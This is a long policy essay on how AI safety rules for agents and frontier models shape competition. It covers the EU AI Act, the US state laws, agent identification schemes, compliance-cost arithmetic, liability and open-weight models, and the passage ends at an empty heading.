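Suppose a city council uses an agent to help allocate housing assistance. A software company built the agent on a large AI lab's model, and the agent looks up incomes through a tool that another company maintains. The tool returns an outdated income, the agent uses it without checking, and a family loses its place.

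The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the provider of the model (the laboratory), the provider of the system (the software company) and the deployer (the council). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the result for agents as a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it.

The laboratory has to give the software company information about its model, but cannot foresee every tool and setting. If the system counts as high-risk, the software company must design it so that people can oversee it, including by stopping it. Doing that well requires more detail about the model than the laboratory has to disclose. The council must follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the Act doesn't clearly oblige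 the council to carry out the oversight measures that the software company specified. They find this odd, because the deployer is closest to what the agent does. The maker of the income tool falls outside the Act's main categories, and only its contracts bind it to cooperate.

The family cannot sue under the Act, although it may have a claim under other European law. It depends on regulators to enforce the Act, and they may have trouble keeping up. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, while METR had 30 for a much narrower set of risks.

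Much depends on whether an agent counts as high-risk, and that depends partly on what its provider intends it for. This test is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost anything. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

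The Act addresses some of these gaps. If the council used a general office agent for high-risk work, the council would become the provider, and the original provider would have to help it comply unless that provider had clearly ruled out such uses. Enforcement will show how serious the remaining gaps are, but the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, and some not until August 2028. The voluntary code for the most capable models mentions agent identification methods as a possible safeguard but does not require any.

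Britain's CMA takes a simpler approach, treating an agent's conduct as the business's own. A harmed customer knows whom to pursue without having to work out whether the model, the software or the tool was at fault. But the business may know least about the model, and a small one may lack the bargaining power to recover its losses from its suppliers. The CMA's guidance also doesn't help when the agent belongs to the customer. If a shopper's own agent misbehaves on a shop's website, the shop might blame the shopper, the agent's operator or the model's developer. A signed request would identify the operator, but it wouldn't establish who should pay.

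### Who keeps the list

Agents can be identified without a central authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographically generated identifiers, which are unique without any company issuing them. Web Bot Auth needs little more than a web address and a key. Meunier and Major argue that this suits small operators as well as large ones, because the alternative, buying dedicated internet addresses, is slow and expensive and requires specialist knowledge.

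A shop that has never heard of an agent's address learns little from a valid signature. Most shops won't investigate every newcomer and will instead use a list someone else has checked, which gives whoever keeps the list influence over which agents reach customers. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) supports signed requests as a standard but objects to Cloudflare's place in it. He calls Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp" and thinks this role is good for its business but bad for an open system.

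Cloudflare has a commercial interest in which agents it recognises, because it sells Browser Rendering, a remote browser that agents can use, which competes with Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Both competitors were asking Cloudflare for recognition when it launched its list of "signed agents" in August 2025. It admitted them in the first group, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Lee writes in *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's announcement of the list, that Cloudflare also labels Browser Rendering's traffic as automated. So far Cloudflare seems to treat its competitors even-handedly, but four admissions it chose to publicise are weak evidence of how it treats little-known applicants.

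Defenders of the standard reply that nobody has to rely on Cloudflare's list. Cloudflare itself has proposed a simple registry format, a list of addresses where sites can find agents' keys, which anyone could write and any site could import. An IETF draft adds a card on which an operator states its agent's purpose and expected request rate. A trade association could publish a list for its members' shops, and an agent rejected from one list could apply to another. This is a good answer if several lists attract users, but an open format will do little to weaken Cloudflare's position if most site owners keep the list that comes with their security software.

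The standard makes signing voluntary, and Meunier and Major insist that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. Sites may block unsigned agents anyway. *Verified AI agents*, a guide from Edge Network, which sells protection against bots, gives site owners sample code that sends signed agents to a separate service, admits visitors who seem human and blocks all other automation. The guide calls adoption "early and uneven", and notes that Google signs requests from its browsing agent but not from its search crawler. Google can leave its crawler unsigned because sites want to appear in its search results, an advantage that an unknown agent lacks.

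The published terms only partly show how Cloudflare admits bots. A developer applies through an online form and must show that its bot identifies itself honestly and behaves well, for instance by respecting sites' instructions to crawlers. Cloudflare can remove a bot for offences that include leaving security flaws unpatched. The dashboard does not show rejected applicants a reason, so they have to ask customer support. An older version of the rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several websites so that the bot would show up in Cloudflare's samples of traffic, but this would have shut out a new agent with a few dozen users. The October 2026 terms do not mention the threshold or any fee.

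Visa requires more than Cloudflare does. A developer must become an approved participant, join Visa's agent protocol and its token and passkey services, complete certification programmes, meet compliance and security requirements, and enter the agent in Visa's registry. Stolen cards and mistaken orders cost money, so a card network has a stronger case for strict checks than a company that filters web traffic. It is unclear how much these steps cost a developer. A large laboratory can assign a team to them, but a start-up with five engineers might have to reach shops through a bigger firm that Visa has already approved, and would then depend on that firm as well as on Visa. Visa and Cloudflare could answer much of the objection that their checks favour large firms by publishing how many applications they refuse, how long approval takes and why they turn developers away.

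## Compliance costs and who can afford them

Visa's certification steps may take a start-up almost as much work as they take a large laboratory, but the laboratory can spread that work over far more purchases. Many safety duties are similar, since a firm writes one safety plan and pays for one yearly audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Economists call such expenses fixed costs.

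### The arithmetic of entry

Suppose a start-up is deciding whether to sell a new agent. It will enter only if it expects to earn back what it spends on building the product and on obeying the rules. The smallest number of sales that makes entry worthwhile is

q* = (K + F) / (p − c)

where K is the cost of entry, F the cost of compliance, p the price and c the unit cost. To take illustrative figures, let K be $10 million, and let customers pay $20 for something that costs $10 to provide. With no safety rule, the start-up has to sell 1.0 million units. A rule that costs $2 million to follow raises that to 1.2 million. If the start-up thinks it can win 1.1 million customers, the rule keeps it out.

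A rule that costs $2 million to comply with would barely affect a large firm. The cost is 10% of revenue for a firm that sells $20 million a year, but 0.01% for one that sells $20 billion.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), explained why a large firm might welcome such a rule. A measure that raises everyone's costs can be profitable for a firm if it hurts competitors more, because prices rise when competitors produce less or stay out of the market. In the example, a firm that sells a billion units pays a fifth of a cent per unit to comply, or $2 million. If having fewer competitors lets it charge one cent more per unit, it takes in an extra $10 million. Salop and Scheffman noted that this is safer than a price war, in which the large firm must lose money first and hope to recover it later. They listed lobbying for regulation as one way to raise rivals' costs.

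The rule raises the minimum by F/K, the ratio of the compliance cost to the cost of entry. A $2 million compliance cost adds 20% when entry costs $10 million but only 0.2% when it costs $1 billion. Paperwork alone is therefore unlikely to decide who trains the most capable models. The critics' argument is stronger for firms that build agents on rented models, because those firms can start with very little money.

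The formula also treats the price and the number of customers as fixed, but a safety rule can change both. Shops may be more willing to admit an unknown company's agent if it has passed an audit they trust. The start-up would then pay F but gain sales it could not otherwise have made.

### Who the laws cover

Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms. An exempt start-up has an F of zero and needs 1.0 million sales again, while its established competitors pay the $2 million. A revenue threshold also limits the burden on a growing firm when the rule first applies to it. The $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for a firm reaching a $500 million threshold, but would be 2% if the threshold were $100 million.

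The frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a technology giant cannot avoid these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes their shared template as a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models across the country.

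Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act covers a firm only if it also has more than $100 million in computing costs, a condition that Davis Wright Tremaine does not mention.

California's SB 53 is an example of the two-tier approach. Under the text archived by AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), any frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that those companies' models might become dangerous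 later and need further legislation.

A start-up that downloads a powerful model and adapts it appears to fall outside SB 53, because the law's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the developer itself used.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. European Commission guidelines treat the use of more than 10^23 operations in training as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of these models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect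 the model from theft.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Any general-purpose model |
| Heavier duties | Also over $500m revenue | Same | Same | Model above 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
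| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No, though a voluntary code generally expects outside evaluation |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Heavier duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

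Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute, has put at least one model from France's Mistral above the EU's compute threshold but below the American one. Although Mistral is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, that model would be subject to the EU's heavier duties, but to none of the three states' duties. The EU's code of practice lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways, which reduces F but doesn't eliminate it.

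The fines also favour large firms. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just over the American threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's percentage fine rises with a firm's revenue, but the alternative, a fine of up to €15 million, could in principle take three-quarters of a year's revenue from a firm with annual sales of €20 million. The Commission would be unlikely to go that far because its fines must be proportionate.

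Of the requirements in these laws, Illinois's audit comes closest to the F in the formula. The first audits are not due until 2028, so nobody knows what they will cost, though a shortage of qualified auditors may push the price up. An early draft of SB 53 also required audits, but lawmakers postponed them until 2030 to give a new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped the requirement. If Illinois's audits begin before there are enough auditors, the largest laboratories are likely to hire the best ones first.

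### Where an exemption stops helping

A start-up that is exempt from a law may still face similar requirements in its contracts with customers and suppliers. A bank that has to account for the software it uses may demand the same evidence from every supplier, large or small. Many corporate buyers already refuse software from companies without a SOC 2 report, which covers a security audit that no general law requires. AI laboratories can also pass on duties by requiring firms that build on their models to monitor users, keep records or cover the cost of claims. A small firm that rents a model from one of three leading suppliers has little power to refuse these terms.

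*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, a failed California bill, would also have covered auditors and the companies that supply computing power. The narrower scope keeps legal duties away from small firms, but neither law regulates what a developer may put in its contracts.

Thresholds can also discourage growth. In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms clustered just below that threshold between 1995 and 2007, and estimated that the laws cost firms above it the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. A developer with $490 million in revenue would be foolish to turn customers away to avoid a $2 million expense. It would have more reason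 to do so if crossing the threshold meant that its only product could be blocked.

A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance and can stop at 9 × 10^25 operations. It can also improve a model with little computing power, for example by training it on a stronger model's answers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, like California, counts the computing power used for later material modifications as well as the original run. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones, but it can still stay below the threshold by using less computing power overall.

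The opposite problem is that a fixed line catches more firms as computing gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $111 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $28 million after four years, and a threshold that once picked out a few giants applies to firms of ordinary size. The EU's line is ten times lower, so a run that reaches it costs only about $11 million today. A $2 million duty would add 18% to that run, compared with 1.8% at the American line. (Both percentages overstate the effect on the whole project, since a final training run is only part of what a model costs.)

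Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Its 90% ranges are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also tests a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and finds that this would cover about 14 to 16 models each year. A moving threshold would exempt more of the firms that are catching up, but using one means assuming that an older level of capability becomes safe once something stronger exists.

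The American revenue test keeps most newly covered firms from facing the heavier duties. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

By those criteria, compute is a better measure than capability, even though capability is more closely related to the danger. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define covered models by what they can do, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. Under such a definition, a developer could not avoid coverage by training efficiently. But it might have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applies, which is another fixed cost for firms of every size.

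### Tests that could block a release

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer that publishes its model's risks can still release the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stronger rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

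The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published the same month would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold little, which the state laws would leave in the lighter tier. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025), so its later proposal exempts more firms. Anthropic is far above both revenue thresholds.

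Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could afford the testing. His objection largely doesn't apply to direct duties, because no ordinary small company would meet Anthropic's definition. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though WIRED noted that a handful of well-funded start-ups arguably soon could.

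In a 2024 opinion piece, the venture capital firm a16z makes a better argument, predicting that duties will begin when an open model becomes a threat to the large companies. Revenue and compute thresholds do work this way, since they catch a challenger just as it starts to compete seriously. A $2 million audit is a small burden for a company of that size, but a government block on its model would be much more serious. Google could live on its advertising income during a suspension, whereas a challenger with one model would lose nearly all its sales. Investors would allow for that risk even if the government never used the power.

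How much challengers should worry about the government's power to block a model depends on how easily the government could use it. Anthropic's framework offers several options, including one in which the agency could act only through a court and only on listed violations. The company then circulated a draft federal bill with a narrow version of the power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, which the draft defines as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The law firm adds that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. Challengers would therefore have little reason to fear a block under this draft, but the power to block would also give the public little protection. Business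 Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, lists them as risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, independent testing with a government power to block, evaluators embedded in the companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. In September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a less detailed Senate plan, also aimed at the most advanced models.

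According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), state agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing that Amodei wants, and states could adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum. Neither InfoCom nor Common Dreams reports a new revenue or compute threshold, so the June definition is still the best guide to which companies his rules would cover.

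Unlike a fixed cost, the waiting period most hurts the laboratory with the best model, which can't use that model for research while open-weight developers a few months behind get time to catch up. It would therefore be an odd choice for a company trying only to protect its lead. However, Amodei also asks the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He argues that a larger American lead would give firms room to be careful. These controls would raise costs for the Chinese firms that offer the cheapest open-weight models, so the full package may favour the American leaders more than the waiting period alone does.

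Senate negotiators from both parties discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Companies could challenge a blocked release in court. Government auditors would reduce the fixed cost of compliance, F, for every developer if the public paid for them. However, Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and a vague standard adds its own fixed cost because each firm needs lawyers to guess what it means.

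The Senate plan seemed unlikely to become law in September, when President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. The bill to watch in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal rules, and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A developer might therefore have to satisfy both a federal auditor and a stricter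 state one, which would cost more than complying with a single national rule. Technology groups use this as an argument for overriding state laws altogether.

### What happened under earlier rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and gives economists their best recent evidence on how digital regulation affects competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. One week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. Across all suppliers, both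 changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect to six months after. Nearly all suppliers of web technology lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites not bound by the GDPR also cut back on outside suppliers.

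In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Because the law reached most of the store at once, their estimates depend heavily on comparing the store before and after it took effect, and other changes to the store in those months could account for part of the decline.

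These results carry over only partly to AI. The GDPR applied to almost any firm that handled Europeans' personal data, with a few concessions for small firms on matters such as record-keeping. SB 53 and its counterparts put their heavier duties on a handful of companies, so they are unlikely to drive a third of AI start-ups out of business. The GDPR's effect on the choice of suppliers is a better guide. Website owners who feared a fine kept Google and dropped companies they knew less about. A hospital or council choosing a model for an agent might likewise prefer the laboratory whose documents satisfy its lawyers. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to small firms as well as large ones, which makes them more like the GDPR than any of the American frontier laws are. If the GDPR's effects recur in AI, they are most likely to do so under these rules, which begin in December 2027.

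The GDPR studies measured competition but not most of the privacy people gained. Studies of AI rules would have a similar gap, because the rules' main benefit would be preventing break-ins and attacks, and researchers can't directly count incidents that didn't happen.

Rules that require approval before a firm can operate or sell have had longer-lasting effects. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, examined American cement makers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. His model of how firms enter, invest and leave suggested that the amendments significantly raised the cost of opening a plant. He estimated that cement buyers and producers together lost $810 million to $3.2 billion, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. An ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have missed this loss and wrongly suggested that existing firms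 lost out, when they gained from facing fewer newcomers.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) found that stricter American drug approval reduced research productivity most at small firms. Larger firms also became less productive, but they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from lower productivity. Amodei compares AI to drugs and aircraft when he argues for testing before release. In the same essay, he complains that drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps discover.

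Unlike the AI proposals, drug approval applies to the smallest laboratory as well as the largest manufacturer. An AI testing rule with a $500 million threshold would spare most newcomers. It would be more like drug approval if Congress lowered the threshold or if a fixed compute threshold came to cover many more firms.

### Audits compared with liability

Legislators could rely instead on liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm its agents cause. Its cost grows with use. If a firm expects to pay out ℓ dollars per unit sold, the entry condition becomes

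q* = K / (p − c − ℓ)

With the earlier figures, an expected payout of $1.67 per unit raises the minimum from 1.0 million to 1.2 million sales, as the $2 million audit did, so the two rules are equally hard on a newcomer of that size. At a billion units, the audit still costs $2 million, while liability costs $1.67 billion. Under liability, a large firm gets no advantage from its size unless its agents cause less harm per sale or its lawyers settle claims more cheaply. Legal fees may also be a fixed cost for a start-up that has to defend even one lawsuit.

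Several bills would extend liability for agents. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would both let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the firms that build or operate the agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on another House draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages. Individuals cannot sue under the Illinois law. According to InfoCom, Amodei's November proposal would still allow ordinary claims for damages against a company that had followed all the new rules.

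The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the main weaknesses of liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so a company with $20 million in assets that causes $1 billion in damage can pay at most 2% of the damage. Such a company has less reason to be careful than a rich one, so liability favours small, reckless firms. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers might charge a new firm with no record a high minimum premium, which would again be a fixed cost.

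Firms can also escape a lawsuit because nobody knows what they did. Services Australia could not have sued over the Medicare break-in before OpenAI disclosed it. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents. Part of the cost of that duty grows with use. OpenAI's search of its old logs costs more than $500,000 a day, which would use up the example's $2 million within four days. A small firm with a few hundred agents would have far less to search.

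Liability works least well for rare disasters, which is why most proposals combine liability for everyone with audits for a few powerful developers. Most firms can afford to refund a customer or repair a database after something goes wrong. No firm could compensate the victims of a biological attack, so the case for testing for that risk in advance is strong, even if it reduces competition somewhat.

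Pooled funding for the tests can reduce that cost for small developers. Anthropic's framework mentions pooling, mainly as a way to keep evaluators independent of the companies they assess. If developers paid in proportion to revenue, the pool would also turn a fixed cost into one that grows with sales. Suppose five developers with combined revenue of $50 billion each need $2 million of audits a year. Through the pool, a newcomer with $500 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and a firm with $20 billion would pay $4 million.

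## Open-weight models and duties their developers cannot carry out

Pooled funding would help a small developer pay for safety tests, but money would not let a developer supervise a model that strangers run on their own computers. Many safety duties depend on the model being hosted, meaning that it stays on the developer's servers and people use it through an app or an API. The developer of a hosted model can read the logs, ban a customer, quickly tighten a filter or switch the model off. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

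### Substitutes for monitoring, safeguards and withdrawal

The developer of a downloaded model receives no record of what people do with it, so it learns of an attack only if a victim or a researcher reports one. A company that hosts the model for others can do some of the monitoring instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* reports that its weights are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, which is too much for a single consumer machine. Most people will therefore use a copy on a cloud company's servers, and that company can keep logs and refuse customers as a closed laboratory does. A criminal group with money can still rent servers and install the model itself, and smaller models need no host.

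Moonshot has some influence over the hosts. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that companies offering the model as a service must sign an agreement with Moonshot if they take in more than $20 million a year. Moonshot could use that agreement to require monitoring, although the conditions Metro Libre describes concern only revenue and branding.

Safeguards are harder to replace. The developer of a hosted model can run a filter that inspects requests and answers, but an open-weight developer can only train the model to refuse, and other people can undo that training. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals makes a model answer questions it would previously have declined, but doesn't make it more capable.

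A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous ability out. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro by removing data related to hacking from the text the model learned from and the simulated tasks it practised on, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often but still beat its predecessor, K3. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

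Filtering has limits because much of what makes a model good at programming also makes it good at hacking. It may work better in parts of biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from everyday skills. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing skills back in. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, and K3's weights were already public. One company's filter also doesn't restrict other companies' models. In the comparison that IT之家 reproduces, a DeepSeek model scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, more than Moonshot's filtered model.

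Nobody can recall a released model, so precautions have to come before the release. One method is staged release, in which the developer first offers a hosted version and publishes the weights later. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's cyber capabilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 11 days allowed time for a preliminary test, but neither institute had the power to delay the release. A longer gap would also give software companies time to repair flaws that the new model can find. Testers need to try a version with its refusals removed, because an attacker would use that version.

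### California's shutdown duty

California nearly enacted SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Open-source developers objected that they could never promise to stop copies on other people's computers.

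Wiener narrowed the duty that summer to training runs, models and modified versions that the developer itself controlled. This made the duty possible to obey but useless against released weights, because it no longer covered copies outside the developer's control. Opponents still objected. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might disappear.

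Another part of the bill would have affected open-weight developers more. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor modified versions of them posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer that published its weights might therefore have had to defend itself in court over a stranger's altered copy. Responsibility would have passed to the person who modified the model only if the modification was very large and cost more than $10 million.

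Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were, so the veto did not settle the argument over open weights. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no shutdown duty.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers of ordinary models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and preparing information for firms that build on the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

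Many open-weight models don't meet this standard. European Commission guidelines from 2025 rule out licences that allow only non-commercial use or add restrictions above a certain number of users. Moonshot's special agreement for large hosts would probably disqualify K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* explains that K3's licence also imposes commercial obligations.

The exemption also ends at the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. Above it, the heavier duties apply even if a developer publishes the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models used roughly twice that many operations.

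The EU's voluntary code of practice sensibly requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. But the AI Act itself lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight provider could take down its own copy, but other copies would keep circulating. It isn't clear whether the Commission would fine a provider for failing to remove copies it can't control.

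Firms that modify a model take on the duties of a model provider only if they change it substantially. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, that is about 7 × 10^24, which would cost some $7 million at the illustrative prices used earlier. A start-up that adapts an open model to handle insurance claims will be far below the threshold, so the test protects small firms well. But it misses the modification that matters most for safety, removing a model's refusals, because that takes very little computing.

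A firm below the threshold can still have duties for the product it builds. If it sells a high-risk system, it must meet the rules for those systems, and it may have less documentation than a customer of a closed laboratory would have.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political fight. It nearly matched the leading American models at a much lower price, and its weights were about to become public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of stealing American research through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

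A complete ban was probably never close. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* cites Politico's unnamed sources, who said that senior officials discussed Chinese models but did not seriously consider an outright ban. Companies also had reason to worry about milder measures. On 17 July Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote on X that the government didn't need a ban. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026), he argued that informal guidance from each agency could create enough legal uncertainty to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models, and that the guidance would need little justification.

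On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and about 20 others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and asked politicians to avoid "premature restrictions". They also acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

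OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, says that more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, which does not commit signatories to publishing a model or to opposing the kind of informal pressure Ball had described a week earlier. His post may not have represented the company's view. Many other signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that run them.

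Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

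He has a good argument against a ban, and it counts in his favour that he opposed a measure that would have helped his company. But other measures could also weaken competitors. A crackdown on distillation would, like chip controls, slow Anthropic's cheaper Chinese rivals, whereas compulsory testing would bind Anthropic as well.

### What has happened since

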